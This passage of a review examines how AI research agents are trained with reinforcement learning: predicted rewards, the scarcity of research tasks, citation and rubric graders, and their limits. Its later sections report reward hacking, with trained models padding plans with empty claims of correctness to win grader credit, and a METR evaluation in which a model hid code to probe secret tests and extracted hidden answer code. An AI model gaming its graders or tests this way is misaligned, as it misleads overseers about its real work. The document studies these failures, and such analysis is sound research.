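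Their analysis treats a predicted score as the sum of the true score, a systematic error (the bias) and random noise. Noise makes training less efficient but tends to average out, whereas bias limits how good the agent can become, however long training lasts. GRPO automatically removes bias that is the same for every attempt in a group. If the predictor overrates each attempt by 0.2, the group's average also rises by 0.2, and the advantages stay the same. Bias is harmful when it favors some attempts over others.

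WMRL uses the real scores to make two corrections. It fits a curve that converts each predicted score into the real score it usually corresponds to, and updates the curve as new results come in. It also gives more weight to groups with real scores. This weight is 2 when the predictor's squared error equals its level at the end of a warm-up period, and 3 when the squared error is twice that level. If the predictions become useless, training relies mostly on the real runs.

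The table gives the 9-billion-weight agent's average percentile on the human leaderboards of two sets of contests that it had not trained on.

| Rewards used in training | GPU-hours | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | – | 9.6 | 23.9 |
| Real scores only | 1,174 | 18.8 | 31.2 |
| Predicted scores only | 330 | 16.1 | 28.0 |
| Both, with corrections | 349 | 21.6 | 32.8 |

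Training on predictions from a frozen copy of the original model produced most of the improvement that training on real scores did. Adding a few real scores and the corrections made the improvement slightly larger than training on real scores alone, with less than a third of the compute. That small lead may be luck, because a model should not normally learn more from predictions than from the results they replace.

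This is encouraging for a research loop, because it suggests that a model can learn from its own judgment with occasional help from real results. It also fits Wang and colleagues' finding that records matter more than the strength of the predictor. But a language model's training data often describes the methods that work in Kaggle contests. Predicting the effect of a new architecture is harder, and no one has yet shown that a model can train itself this way to do it.

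The correction curve can shrink or stretch the differences between predicted scores, but it never reverses their order. If the predictor ranks a harmful change above a useful one, as GPT-6 Sol did on NanoChat, the curve cannot fix the ranking, and only the groups with real scores counteract the error. In LM2LM, the predictor can read that the particular change failed and rank it lower next time.

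### Good ideas that the predictor underrates

Running the highest-rated proposals is an effective way to find changes the predictor overrates, but it misses those the predictor underrates. Suppose the predictor predicts that an unfamiliar architecture will raise the loss, when it would lower the loss by more than any known change. The proposal gets a low reward, so the proposer learns to avoid it. The builder never runs it, so there is never a result to correct the prediction.

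The predictor's mistakes matter most for original ideas, because there are few similar records to base a prediction on. Small pilot experiments, like those of Foster and colleagues, could expose some of these mistakes. A lab could also reserve part of its budget for proposals the predictor is uncertain about. The random runs in LM2LM served a similar purpose and led to worse results, but only about 100 runs were available, so each one used for exploration delayed the correction of an overrated change.

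Lin and colleagues also judged each proposal separately, rewarding it for the gain it was expected to bring by itself. An experiment that brought no gain but revealed why training was failing would therefore earn nothing, although human researchers often run experiments for that reason. They list complete research projects as future work. They also did not use the proposer's discoveries to train a better proposer, so the experiment covers a single round of improvement.

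## The shortage of research problems and records to learn from

Premise 3 is that there are enough varied research problems to train on. The proposer that Si and colleagues trained had one prompt per task and converged on two safe ideas, while MLE-Ideator was trained on a thousand different situations and its ideas stayed varied. Even a thousand would not last long in a research loop, because GRPO has little left to reinforce once a model reliably solves its training problems. Each round therefore needs new and harder problems.

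### Why research is harder to collect than text or mathematics

Research records are scarcer than text or mathematics problems because someone has to pay for an experiment to produce each one. Developers can gather text in bulk because people write it for their own purposes. A mathematics problem takes some effort to write, but it needs only a question and an answer that a program can check. By contrast, the 2,653 research records that Wang and colleagues collected took an average of about 65 GPU-hours each to produce. Records of the largest experiments are rarer still, because even a rich company can afford only a few full-size training runs and usually keeps the details private.

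*The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) points out that when researchers write up a project, they make it look more orderly than it was and leave out failed experiments, rejected hypotheses and abandoned approaches. A model that learns only from papers therefore rarely sees which plausible ideas don't work. *Discovery Foundation Models* (2026) argues that the reason for a failure matters too. A model should learn something different from an experiment with too few repeats to detect an effect than from a well-run experiment that could not separate two explanations.

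Gong, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Scientific Exploration from Human Research Decision Trajectories*, tried to recover the missing steps from Git, which programmers use to save successive versions of their code. They started with about 15,000 papers from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and found matching code for about 5,000. More than half of those projects had fewer than five versions saved before the paper appeared, probably because many researchers upload only the finished code. They recovered usable sequences of research decisions from 599 projects, or about 4% of the papers.

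Even these histories seem to omit many failures. Of the 13,271 decisions that Gong and colleagues extracted, 76% stayed in the project until the end. Douglas estimated that about 5% of Noam Shazeer's ideas succeed. The figures are not directly comparable, because many of the extracted decisions are routine choices such as adding a dataset, but the gap suggests that researchers rarely save the code for ideas that fail quickly.

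A solved research problem also loses much of its value for training. AlphaZero could learn from millions of chess games that started from the same position, because the games played out differently. But if a developer asks a current model how to stop a neural network from memorizing its training data, the model may suggest dropout, a well-known method that switches off random parts of the network during training. Dropout is already in the model's own training data, so rewarding that answer would strengthen recall more than research skill. Developers can instead use results published after the model's training data ends, but only a few months' worth are available at any time, and the next model's training data will include them.

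### What it costs to have people build tasks

The obvious remedy is to pay people to write new problems. For an article in Epoch AI's newsletter, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI companies and at startups that sell RL environments. An environment is the setting in which a model acts, such as a folder of code or a copy of a website. Each task in an environment has a goal and a way to score the attempt.

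Most tasks cost $200 to $2,000, but a very complex software task can cost $20,000. A copy of a simple website also costs about $20,000, and one interviewee mentioned about $300,000 for a good copy of a product like Slack. Exclusive use costs four to five times as much. Barber and Denain cite a news report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in a year. That is still small next to the projected $19 billion they give for OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2026.

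The startup Mechanize estimates that training on one task uses about $2,400 of compute, so a cheap but faulty task can waste more money than it cost to build. Research tasks could waste even more. Lin and colleagues calculated a cost of $639 per experiment for a model with 486 million weights, and at that price one GRPO group of eight attempts would cost about $5,100.

The interviewees' main concern was reward hacking. A model might look up the solution online or find it in a later version of the code that the task's author forgot to remove. Closing such gaps takes many rounds of testing. Several interviewees also wanted tasks that a model solves at least 2% to 3% of the time. At 2.5%, the chance of at least one success is 80% in a group of 64 attempts but only 18% in a group of eight. A task that no model solves may be impossible, so one founder wanted a person to solve it first without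 seeing the answer. When a model passes a task about 70% of the time, the developer may replace it with a harder one.

Buyers also want tasks that vary in difficulty and build on common skills. The interviewees said that finding experts to write such tasks is easier than managing the experts and checking their work. One researcher worried about contractors secretly having a language model write the tasks.

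Most of the growth is in coding and office work, not AI research, although one public marketplace offers to pay for research environments such as the nanoGPT speedrun. AI companies build some environments themselves, partly to keep their training priorities secret and partly because they already employ experts in AI research. The public market therefore shows only some of the research tasks the companies have.

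### Generating machine-learning tasks automatically

Cai, Saeidi and Behl (2026), in *ML-AutoResearch*, used OpenAI's GPT-5 to create research tasks without human help.

1. GPT-5 listed 1,000 topics in machine learning, such as detecting anomalies in tables.
2. For each topic, it proposed a task and a dataset. The system looked for the dataset on Hugging Face, a public library of models and data, and dropped 86 topics for which it found no valid match.
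3. GPT-5 wrote a simple baseline solution and a program to score improvements.
4. GPT-5 then attempted the task. If something broke, it either repaired the code using the error message or wrote the code again from scratch. Another 359 tasks never worked, which left 555.
5. GPT-5 attempted each remaining task up to 256 times. The researchers collected about 34,000 attempts and kept 17,000 after filtering for performance and length.

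GPT-5 beat the baseline in every attempt on 175 tasks, in some attempts on 185, and in none on the other 195. These 195 tasks may be valuable because they are hard, but some may be impossible. The system checked only that a task ran and produced a score, not that a better solution existed.

Cai and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to train smaller Qwen3 models to imitate the selected attempts. They leave RL for later work. The table gives scores averaged over three runs on two benchmarks of machine-learning research tasks.

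| Model | MLGym, before | MLGym, after | MLAgentBench, before | MLAgentBench, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.911 | 0.963 | 0.000 | 0.101 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.892 | 0.973 | 0.044 | 0.215 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.929 | 0.984 | 0.126 | 0.420 |

All the averages rose, though the MLAgentBench scores varied a lot between runs. The researchers found little overlap between the generated tasks and the benchmarks, so the models had probably learned something general. Much of what they learned was engineering discipline, since before training they often repeated useless edits until they ran out of time, and afterwards they usually escaped such loops. The kind of skill they learned may also explain why imitation worked here when fine-tuning on 300 records of proposals made Lin and colleagues' proposer worse.

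A research loop cannot always rely on a stronger teacher. When the open model Qwen3-32B made the attempts instead of GPT-5, which still wrote the tasks, the average MLGym gains shrank to about 3%, and the 8B model did worse than before in one of three runs.

Other projects start from contests that people designed. *MLE-Dojo* (Qiang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) turned more than 200 Kaggle challenges into environments for testing and training, where a model can run code, read the errors and try again. Eight leading models improved their solutions step by step but struggled with long solutions and complicated errors. This test did not measure the effect of training. Zhou and colleagues provide better evidence about RL on similar tasks, since training on their 848 synthetic contests modestly raised medal counts on real ones.

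Automatic generation can produce many tasks, but from a narrow source. GPT-5 chose topics already covered in its training and wrote baselines that it could often beat. A model trained on these tasks may learn to improve an ordinary training script without working on any problem that experts find puzzling.

### Turning published papers into tasks

Papers provide problems that researchers cared about, along with results to check against. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) used 100 papers to build Replica, a set of 310 tasks. They were skeptical of training only on benchmarks, because people have to build them and because an improvement that raises one score often doesn't help elsewhere.

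In each Replica task, an agent has to reproduce one results figure from a paper. It gets the paper with that figure blacked out, internet access, one hour and one-seventh of a powerful GPU. If the original experiment is too large, the agent has to design a smaller one that tests the same claim. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finds the figures and marks them for removal, and the researchers check every task by hand. The 242 training tasks come from machine-learning papers, and the 68 test tasks from papers that apply AI to other sciences.

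No simple program can score this work. A rough figure from a sound small experiment may be better than a perfect copy from an agent that invented the data. Falck and colleagues therefore use a rubric reward, which is a score from a model that grades work against a written list of criteria. Claude Opus 4.7 writes a rubric for each task without seeing the missing figure, so that the criteria focus on the paper's claim instead of details such as the range of an axis. The rubric covers five things:

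- how closely the new figure resembles the original
- how well it supports the paper's claim
- whether the experiment really tests what the paper describes
- how well the agent used its computing time
- whether it worked honestly

GPT-5.5 then acts as the judge. It has ten minutes to examine the agent's code, the record of its work and the original figure, and it can rerun the code. It scores each criterion from 0 to 1, and the average is the reward. The agent never sees the rubric.

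### How well the judge agrees with people

Falck and colleagues paid researchers with completed or ongoing PhDs £150 for each task they assessed. In one study, 19 people provided 76 rankings of attempts at ten tasks. Falck and colleagues deliberately chose tasks on which the rubric judge disagreed with a simpler judge that used the same instructions for every task. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. Without ties, (1 + τ)/2 is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order.

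| Rankings compared | Kendall's τ | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric judge, two runs | 0.66 | 83% |
| Simpler judge, two runs | 0.46 | 73% |
| Two people | 0.30 | 65% |
| Rubric judge and a person | 0.19 | 60% |
| Simpler judge and a person | 0.15 | 58% |

The rubric judge is much more consistent than a person, but it agrees with people only slightly more often than chance. People did not agree strongly with each other either. Using disputed tasks probably lowered all the figures involving people. When the two judges disagreed about a pair, people sided with the rubric judge 63% of the time, which could be luck (p = 0.109).

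Consistent scores are useful in RL because fewer are needed to average out noise. Averaging three scores from the rubric judge reduced the noise as much as averaging eight from the simpler judge. But averaging does not remove bias from the scores, just as it does not remove bias from predicted results.

### Training Faraday

The researchers used these rewards to train Faraday, an agent based on the 27-billion-weight open model Qwen3.6-27B. Faraday can give instructions to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, instead of writing all the code itself, and then decide what to do with the results. Codex ran on the smaller GPT-5.4 mini for most of the training and on GPT-5.5 at the end.

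The training used a version of GRPO with eight attempts at each of ten tasks per update. That comes to about 53,000 attempts over 659 updates, or roughly 27 passes through the same 242 tasks. Paying people £150 per group to rank the eight attempts would have cost about £1 million.

Later in training, the judge also estimated how much each turn, or step in the agent's work, contributed to the result, and these estimates were used to weight the turns. For example, if two turns of equal length have weights of 1.5 and 0.5, an advantage of 1 becomes 1.5 for the first and 0.5 for the second. The average stays the same, but the turn judged more important has more influence on training. When the researchers switched off these weights late in training, the average reward collapsed after about 50 updates.

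Falck and colleagues compared Faraday with Claude Opus 4.8 and with Codex running on GPT-5.5, using eight attempts per task. Faraday had a higher average score than both on 73% of the training tasks and 60% of the test tasks. Its average advantage on the test tasks was 6% over Claude and 8% over GPT-5.5. Before RL, Faraday's Qwen model was the weakest system in the comparison even with access to Codex, so having GPT-5.5 as a tool does not alone explain Faraday's lead.

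The comparison is still biased toward Faraday, because the judge that scored the final test also supplied Faraday's training rewards. To check whether better instructions would close the gap, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.8 rewrite the GPT-5.5 agent's prompt 24 times using the judge's feedback, but the agent barely improved. The researchers also asked people to rank 41 sets of attempts in which the judge had put Faraday well ahead of both rivals, and people ranked Faraday's attempt first in 29 of them. These rankings confirm many of the judge's clearest decisions, but they do not show that people would prefer Faraday on average.

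### Does replication teach discovery?

A replication task has a known answer, so an agent may learn only to recover what people have already found. The paper being replicated supplies the question, the hypothesis and most of the method. The agent also knows from the paper that the idea worked, while a researcher with a new idea doesn't know whether it will. An agent trained this way gets little practice in choosing a question or abandoning a bad idea.

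Falck and colleagues reply that papers leave out so many details that replication requires exploration. The agent has to guess missing settings, decide which parts of an experiment matter, and find out why its first attempt failed. They compare replication to the training of human researchers, who often start by reproducing known results. In one task, a small network failed to learn a timing pattern, and the coding agent tried to set the network's weights by hand. Faraday stopped this and found a way to train the network, as the experiment required. The researchers picked such examples from the tasks where Faraday had its largest leads, so the examples don't show how common this behavior is.

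Models' training data already covers famous papers, which complicates the argument. Every agent scored lower on newer papers, perhaps because its training data contained less about them, although newer experiments also tend to be larger. Falck and colleagues argue that this prior exposure matters little, because the training data may include the original figure but not the steps that produced it, which nobody recorded.

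They also tested agents on 20 altered tasks from ten papers. Half kept the paper's claim but changed the data, and half changed the claim, usually to its opposite. Faraday scored higher than GPT-5.5 on 19 of the 20. Changing the data is a reasonable test of flexibility, but changing the claim is more troubling because part of the rubric rewards support for the altered claim, even if it is false. For example, one original figure shows that training with the Adam optimizer can become unstable without a certain correction, and the altered claim is that the correction is unnecessary. If the original is right, an honest experiment should contradict the altered claim. The researchers had not compared the judge's scores with human scores on these tasks, and they advise caution about the result.

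Replication therefore gives good practice in designing and running experiments, which a better AI researcher needs, but the evidence that it teaches discovery is weak. Its great advantage is the supply of tasks, which Falck and colleagues estimate could reach 36,000 a year from three large AI conferences. Many would come from less reliable papers than the famous ones in Replica, so the judge would have to reward an agent for correctly reporting that a result does not hold up.

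### Research records inside companies

AI companies' own records may be the best source of research problems. They could include failed experiments, large training runs, and results that no public model has been trained on. *The Last Human-Written Paper* notes that researchers' sessions with AI assistants record failures, settings and changes of plan as text, but there is no standard way to preserve them as part of the research.

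Little is public about whether companies train models on these records. Gong and colleagues offer a small public substitute. They had a model predict a project's next decision from the decisions before it. A judge gave each prediction up to two points for changing the same part of the project as the human researchers did and up to two for making the same kind of change. The average score was 1.33 without help and 1.62 when the model received general advice that Claude Opus 5 had drawn from the histories of 19 other projects. Advice drawn only from final papers left the average at 1.33, so the histories contained useful information that the papers lacked.

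Gong and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B on the histories. After fine-tuning, GRPO with similarity to the human decision as the reward raised its score from 1.20 to 1.51. Nobody ran the proposed experiments, so a model that suggested something better than the researchers' choice would have scored poorly. This limits how far such training can improve a model beyond the people it imitates.

Company records could avoid this limit if they include measured results. A developer could give them to a research world model, whose predictions improve greatly with records from the same environment. The developer could also restore an old project, run a new proposal in it, and base the reward on the result. But logs alone are not enough. *From Trajectories to Evidence* (2026) notes that a record of how an experiment came about does not establish what the experiment supports, and that earlier research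 agents were not built to decide which findings to keep. *Rollout Cards* (2026) reports that researchers often discard the detailed records of agents' attempts after publishing a summary. Anyone with a new question then has to run the attempts again.

As agents do more of the research, they will produce complete records as a by-product, so the supply could grow with the loop. But those records would cover only what the agents chose to try, so good ideas that they avoid would stay untested, as with a predictor's records.

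## Grading research that has no single score

Premise 4 is that the score tracks research that matters. A measured loss is a reasonable score for work on training scripts, but much valuable research doesn't improve any measurement. For example, a paper might show that language models can get most of the answers right on a popular reasoning benchmark without seeing the questions. The paper doesn't lower any loss or improve any model, but over the next three years it leads other groups to abandon the benchmark, build better ones, and find that several methods they had relied on worked only on the old one.

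An execution reward for this paper would be zero. A fairer reward would have to wait until the paper's influence became visible. If that takes three years, an RL run with 100 updates would take 300 years, even if all the attempts for each update ran in parallel. The reward would also depend on things outside the model's control, such as whether a competing group published the same finding a month earlier.

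Training therefore needs a substitute that is available immediately. *IdeaScientist* (2026) points out that different substitutes measure different things. For example, a language model's rating shows whether an idea looks good, while a model trained as a reviewer estimates whether a conference would accept it. Researchers have used predicted citations and rubrics as RL rewards.

The aim in both cases is to train research taste, the skill of judging which questions and experiments are worth pursuing before the results are in. Better taste saves compute. If 5% of a researcher's ideas work, as Douglas estimated for Noam Shazeer, each success takes 20 experiments on average, compared with 10 if 10% of the ideas work.

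### Predicted citations as a reward

In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) define a paper's potential impact as the total citations it is likely to receive. They trained one model to predict which papers will have more impact and a second to propose ideas that the first ranks highly.

1. From 2.1 million papers published through 2024, they formed 720,341 pairs. The papers in each pair come from the same field and period, but one has significantly more citations.
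2. They used GRPO to train a judge, which reads two titles and abstracts and picks the paper with more citations. A correct choice earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0.
3. They used the judge to train a proposer, which reads the title and abstract of a recent paper and suggests a follow-up study. It writes a group of proposals for each paper, and the judge compares every pair. A proposal's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins.

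In a group of eight proposals, the judge makes 28 comparisons, and a proposal that beats five of the other seven gets a reward of 0.71. The average reward in a group is always 0.5, because every win for one proposal is a loss for another. Measuring whether the proposals are getting better overall therefore requires a separate test.

The judge itself did well on such tests. An answer counts as correct only if the judge picks the right paper in both orders, as in Wen and colleagues' prediction benchmark, so random guessing would score 25%.

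| What the judge had to predict | Qwen3-4B, before | Qwen3-4B, after | Qwen3-30B, before | Qwen3-30B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations, papers from the training period | 58.1% | 77.3% | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 64.7% | 80.9% | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Review scores at an AI conference | 65.3% | 79.4% | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Attention online | 70.5% | 82.6% | 78.1% | 86.3% |

The larger judge slightly outperformed OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which scored 81.6% on the first test. Tong and colleagues also checked whether the judges had just learned to recognize famous research groups or fashionable topics. They built one set of pairs where both papers had links to the same professor and another where both covered similar topics. Training still improved accuracy on these pairs by 8 to 12 percentage points.

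This is good evidence that a model can learn to predict what a research community will value. But abstracts usually report results, so the judge could often see how an experiment had turned out, which a researcher deciding what to try next can't.

### What the proposer's success shows

Tong and colleagues tested the proposer by having three large language models vote on which of two ideas had the higher potential impact. The trained 30-billion-weight proposer's ideas won 81.5% of the time against those of the same model before training. Against three leading models, its average win rate rose from 30.3% before training to 54.2% after.

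The main measure of the proposer's success was therefore other models' predictions of impact. Nobody carried out the ideas or waited to see whether anyone would cite them, which Tong and colleagues list as a limitation. The three voters had not gone through the citation training, so they were partly independent of the judge. But if language models in general rate ambitious abstracts more highly, a proposer can win their votes by writing more ambitiously.

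A comparison in the paper suggests that less than half of the improvement came from the citation data. When the researchers trained the same proposer with an ordinary Qwen3-4B model as the judge, the proposer still won 73.0% of the time. A proposer that had learned nothing would win 50%, so training with the ordinary judge accounts for 23 of the 31.5 points gained, and training the judge on citations added the other 8.5. On papers published after the training period, citation training added 12.5 of the 33 points gained.

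*Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026) reports a small human check of the larger citation-trained judge. Two annotators compared proposals with real papers, and their ratings of impact matched the judge's in 46 of 60 cases. The annotators were also guessing, so this shows that the judge's ratings partly match human opinion, but not that either is right.

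A proposer can also write its abstract in whatever way the judge associates with highly cited work, because nobody has done the study it describes. The scientists in the training data, by contrast, could normally report a large improvement only if they had obtained one.

### Ranking papers without their results

*TastyBench*, an early-stage research project, had language models judge research ideas without seeing the results. The researchers began with 200 papers from early 2024 on RL for language models, each with at least 20 citations. They kept the 38 that proposed improvements to RL algorithms for mathematics, coding and reasoning, and ranked them by citations gained per month over 15 months. A language model reduced each abstract to its core idea, leaving out the results. Other models then compared the ideas in pairs, and their choices produced a second ranking.

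Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 did poorly, even when asked directly which idea had gained citations faster. Longer technical summaries helped little. With the full introduction and methods, which often hint at the results, Gemini 2.5 Pro's ranking reached a correlation of 0.525 with the real one. These models were current in late 2025, so newer ones may do better.

The contrast with Tong and colleagues' judge is smaller than it looks. Their judge was trained for the task, could read the results, and only had to compare papers with clearly different citation counts. The models in TastyBench had to rank papers that were all at least moderately successful, some of which probably differed mostly by luck. The ranking they were scored against is also noisy because it covers only 38 papers.

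TastyBench questions whether citation rates measure taste. A paper may gain citations quickly because its authors are famous or had enough compute for an impressive experiment. The sample contained only published papers whose experiments had worked, so it could not test whether a model recognizes an idea that will fail. There were also no human results for comparison, so TastyBench concludes only that the models did not have superhuman taste, not that they were worse than people.

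*Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) raises a similar objection, citing earlier research that found citation counts reflect visibility, prestige and professional networks more than quality. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) instead trains models on which journal accepted a paper. Acceptance comes much sooner than citations, but the method has been tried only in the social sciences, and it teaches models to match the opinions of editors and reviewers.

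Citations can also reward mistakes and undervalue important work. In 2021, a citation reward would have encouraged more work like the influential 2020 study that led developers to train large models on too little data. Tong and colleagues note that some important papers receive few citations at first, and a judge trained on early counts would learn to mark them down.

### Rubrics for research plans

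Graders can use a rubric to assess directly whether a piece of research is well designed. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) used rubrics to train a model to write research plans. Their method needs no experiments because it grades only the plans. Falck and colleagues later used a rubric judge to grade Faraday's completed experiments.

A language model read published papers and extracted a research goal from each, along with a rubric of ten things a good plan should include. One goal was to design a system that automatically improves the instructions language models receive for using software tools. Its rubric required, among other things, that the system learn from trial and error and detect when to stop making changes. The machine-learning training set had 6,872 such goals.

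The model being trained, Qwen3-30B, received only the goal. A frozen copy of it graded the plans using the rubric and a reference solution. The grader counted a rubric item as satisfied only if the relevant part of the plan also met seven general guidelines, such as being specific and not wasting effort. The reward was the share of items satisfied, minus 1 if the plan was longer than 750 words or in the wrong format. A plan that satisfied seven of the ten items would earn 0.7, or −0.3 if it was too long. Without the length limit, plans had grown much longer during training, since a longer plan has more chances to mention something on the rubric.

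### What human experts thought of the plans

Goel and colleagues then asked 25 machine-learning experts to compare plans the model wrote before and after training. Three experts assessed each of 100 research goals, with 45 minutes for each assessment. They preferred the trained model's plan 70.0% of the time. When all three agreed, they chose the trained model's plan for 31 goals and the earlier plan for two. The average score rose from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10.

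| Criterion | How often experts preferred the trained model's plan |
|---|---|
| Meets the requirements of the goal | 77.1% |
| Likely to lead to better results | 73.4% |
| Scientific soundness | 72.5% |
| Clear about what to do | 43.7% |
| Feasible, without unnecessary complexity | 36.4% |

This is stronger evidence than a vote by language models, because the experts had no part in the training. It shows that a model can learn to write sounder plans from its own grading. But the experts also found the new plans more complicated and somewhat less clear, which matters because unnecessary experiments cost money. The 73.4% in the table is also a prediction, since nobody carried out the plans.

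Automatic graders agreed with these experts only moderately. Goel and colleagues compared the experts' majority choice with the majority choice of three leading language models and found a Cohen's κ of 0.297, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If both plans were equally likely to win, this would mean the models and experts agreed about 65% of the time. Such a grader can detect an average improvement over many plans but is unreliable for any single plan.

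The method also leaves part of research taste to people. Goel and colleagues intended the human researcher who writes the goal to judge whether it is new and valuable. For the paper about the flawed benchmark, a rubric could reward a careful test of whether models need to see the questions. But the paper's main contribution was the idea of testing this, which the model would be given in the prompt.

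### Why training finds a grader's weaknesses

Reward hacking means raising the score without doing what the score was meant to measure. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a grader's score as a sum of three parts:

score = true quality + bias + random error

A grader's score reflects both the quality of an answer and the grader's bias, which includes any preference unrelated to quality, such as a preference for long answers, flattery or answers that claim to be correct. RL uses only the total score, so if one plan scores 0.1 higher because its design is better and another scores 0.1 higher because it claims to have considered every objection, GRPO reinforces both equally.

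Suppose a model makes such an empty claim in one of every 1,000 plans. A person who reads 20 plans will probably not see one. In a run of 53,000 attempts, about the number used to train Faraday, the claim would appear about 50 times even if it never became more common. Each time, it would tend to raise the plan's reward above the group's average, so training would make it more common. Training is therefore likely to expose even rare mistakes in the grader and reinforce the outputs that exploit them.

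Hacking often becomes serious only after a period of real progress. At first, the plans differ a lot in quality, and many improvements are within the model's reach. Once the model has made those, improving the plans further is hard, but adding a reassuring sentence is as easy as before. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes this pattern, in which the training grader's score and an independent score rise together and then diverge. Predicted experimental results can fail in the same way, as GPT-6 Sol's did without fresh records.

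Goel and colleagues saw the two scores diverge after about 120 updates. The frozen copy's scores kept rising, but scores from the stronger Claude Sonnet 4 no longer confirmed all of the improvements. On cost and effort, the copy's scores rose while Claude's fell. The experts' low marks for feasibility suggest that Claude's scores were right. The researchers used the version from update 100 for their main results. They could choose it because a stronger grader existed, and they note that developers training a leading model would need human experts for this check.

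### How much a better grader helps

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of a grader's quality. They trained a 7-billion-weight model to answer medical and scientific questions, using either a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). Every 25 updates, a panel of three leading models checked whether the trained model deserved credit on the rubric items for which it had newly begun to receive it.

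With the weak grader, the share of new credit that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With the stronger grader, it stayed between 15% and 28%. On a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak grader peaked at update 200 and then lost a quarter of its improvement, while the model trained with the stronger grader kept improving until the end.

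Both graders made the same kinds of mistakes, although the weak one made about seven times as many. They gave full credit to answers that met only part of a requirement, gave credit for statements that were not in the answer, or accepted a related idea in place of the required one. A research grader could easily make the same kinds of mistakes, for instance by passing a plan with one baseline when the rubric requires a comparison with two.

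Better grading solved only part of the problem. Judges who used the rubrics preferred answers from the model trained with the stronger grader, but judges without the rubrics preferred the original model's answers. Training had made the answers more complete, which the rubrics rewarded, but less accurate, concise and relevant. A perfect grader would not have prevented this, because the rubrics did not cover everything that mattered.

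*OPD Before RL* (2026) reports a particularly large effect from answers that claim to be correct. The average rubric score fell from 0.83 to 0.42 when the grader rescored suspicious answers with instructions not to reward such claims by themselves. For one trained model, all eight answers received full marks on 41.2% of the prompts. Identical rubric scores give GRPO no training signal, so rubric hacking also removes the rubric's signal on those prompts.

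*Rubric Dropout* tests a method that ignores a random 30% to 50% of the rubric at each update, so that the model cannot rely on the same items every time. The method reduces hacking with little downside. It should help less against a bias that affects every item, such as a grader's tendency to accept confident claims.

Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning sign that does not require a stronger grader. They show the model the rubric, let it write answers, and measure how much less probable those answers are for the same model without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the model learns the rubric's criteria. In all four main runs, the difference was smallest within 100 updates of the panel's highest score. A developer could therefore use it to decide when to stop training, but it cannot reveal what the rubric leaves out.

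### When a model can influence its own score

Tasks with automatic checks have a similar problem. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organization that tests AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes 50% of the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. METR found more cheating than in any other public model it had tested in the same setup. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

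| How METR treats detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By leaving out those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not reported |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same model and tasks. METR does not consider any of them a robust measurement. METR judged, partly from other evidence, that the model would not enable fully automated AI research.

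Cheating that is scored as success misleads people who read an evaluation, but in training it is rewarded, so the model learns to cheat more. Penalizing the cheating that developers detect helps, but the cheating they miss then earns more reward than the cheating they catch. METR raises this concern about future models, which may appear to misbehave less only because they have learned to avoid detection.

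The same applies whenever a system under training can affect its own score. An AI researcher may write the evaluation code, choose the baseline and report the result, each of which lets it raise the score without improving the research. A rising score is good evidence of progress only if someone outside the system can check how the model got it. Si and colleagues put their evaluation code out of the proposer's reach for this reason. In a research loop, the trained model might also build the graders for its successor, and any weakness it leaves in them could shape the next model.

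### Is judging research easier than doing it?

The case for automated graders depends on the idea that judging work is easier than doing it. For example, multiplying two large prime numbers to check an answer is far easier than finding them from their product. If research is similar, a grader can judge research better than the model it trains can do it, even when both have the same abilities.

Goel and colleagues call this advantage the generator-verifier gap, and they widen it by showing the rubric only to the grader. In a smaller experiment, they trained a 4-billion-weight model on its own grading. By Claude Sonnet 4's grading, the share of rubric items the model's plans satisfied rose from 12.0% to 21.7%. LM2LM provides evidence from measured results, since its trained proposer outperformed GPT-6 Sol, which had predicted its rewards.

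A grader can also learn from hindsight. In *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), one model assessed research proposals in quantum computing, and a second model was shown what happened later. When the first model was wrong, the second revised the first model's written instructions. For example, if a proposal scored highly for novelty only because it claimed to be new, the revised instructions might require better evidence. The researchers kept a revision only if it improved judgments of other proposals and revealed no later results. The first model's assessments improved, even though it was still given only the proposals.

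The opposing view is that much of the value of research appears only years later, so a grader cannot reliably recognize it in advance. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a benchmark of proposals for AI safety research, provides the best direct evidence for this concern. Experienced researchers scored proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers were confident and the scores differed by at least two points out of five.

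Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the best model tested, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were close to the 50% expected from guessing, despite being among the best models at carrying out long tasks, so judging proposals may not be easier for them than doing such tasks. But the margin of error for each model was about 10 percentage points, and the benchmark measures agreement with researchers, not whether the research would have succeeded.

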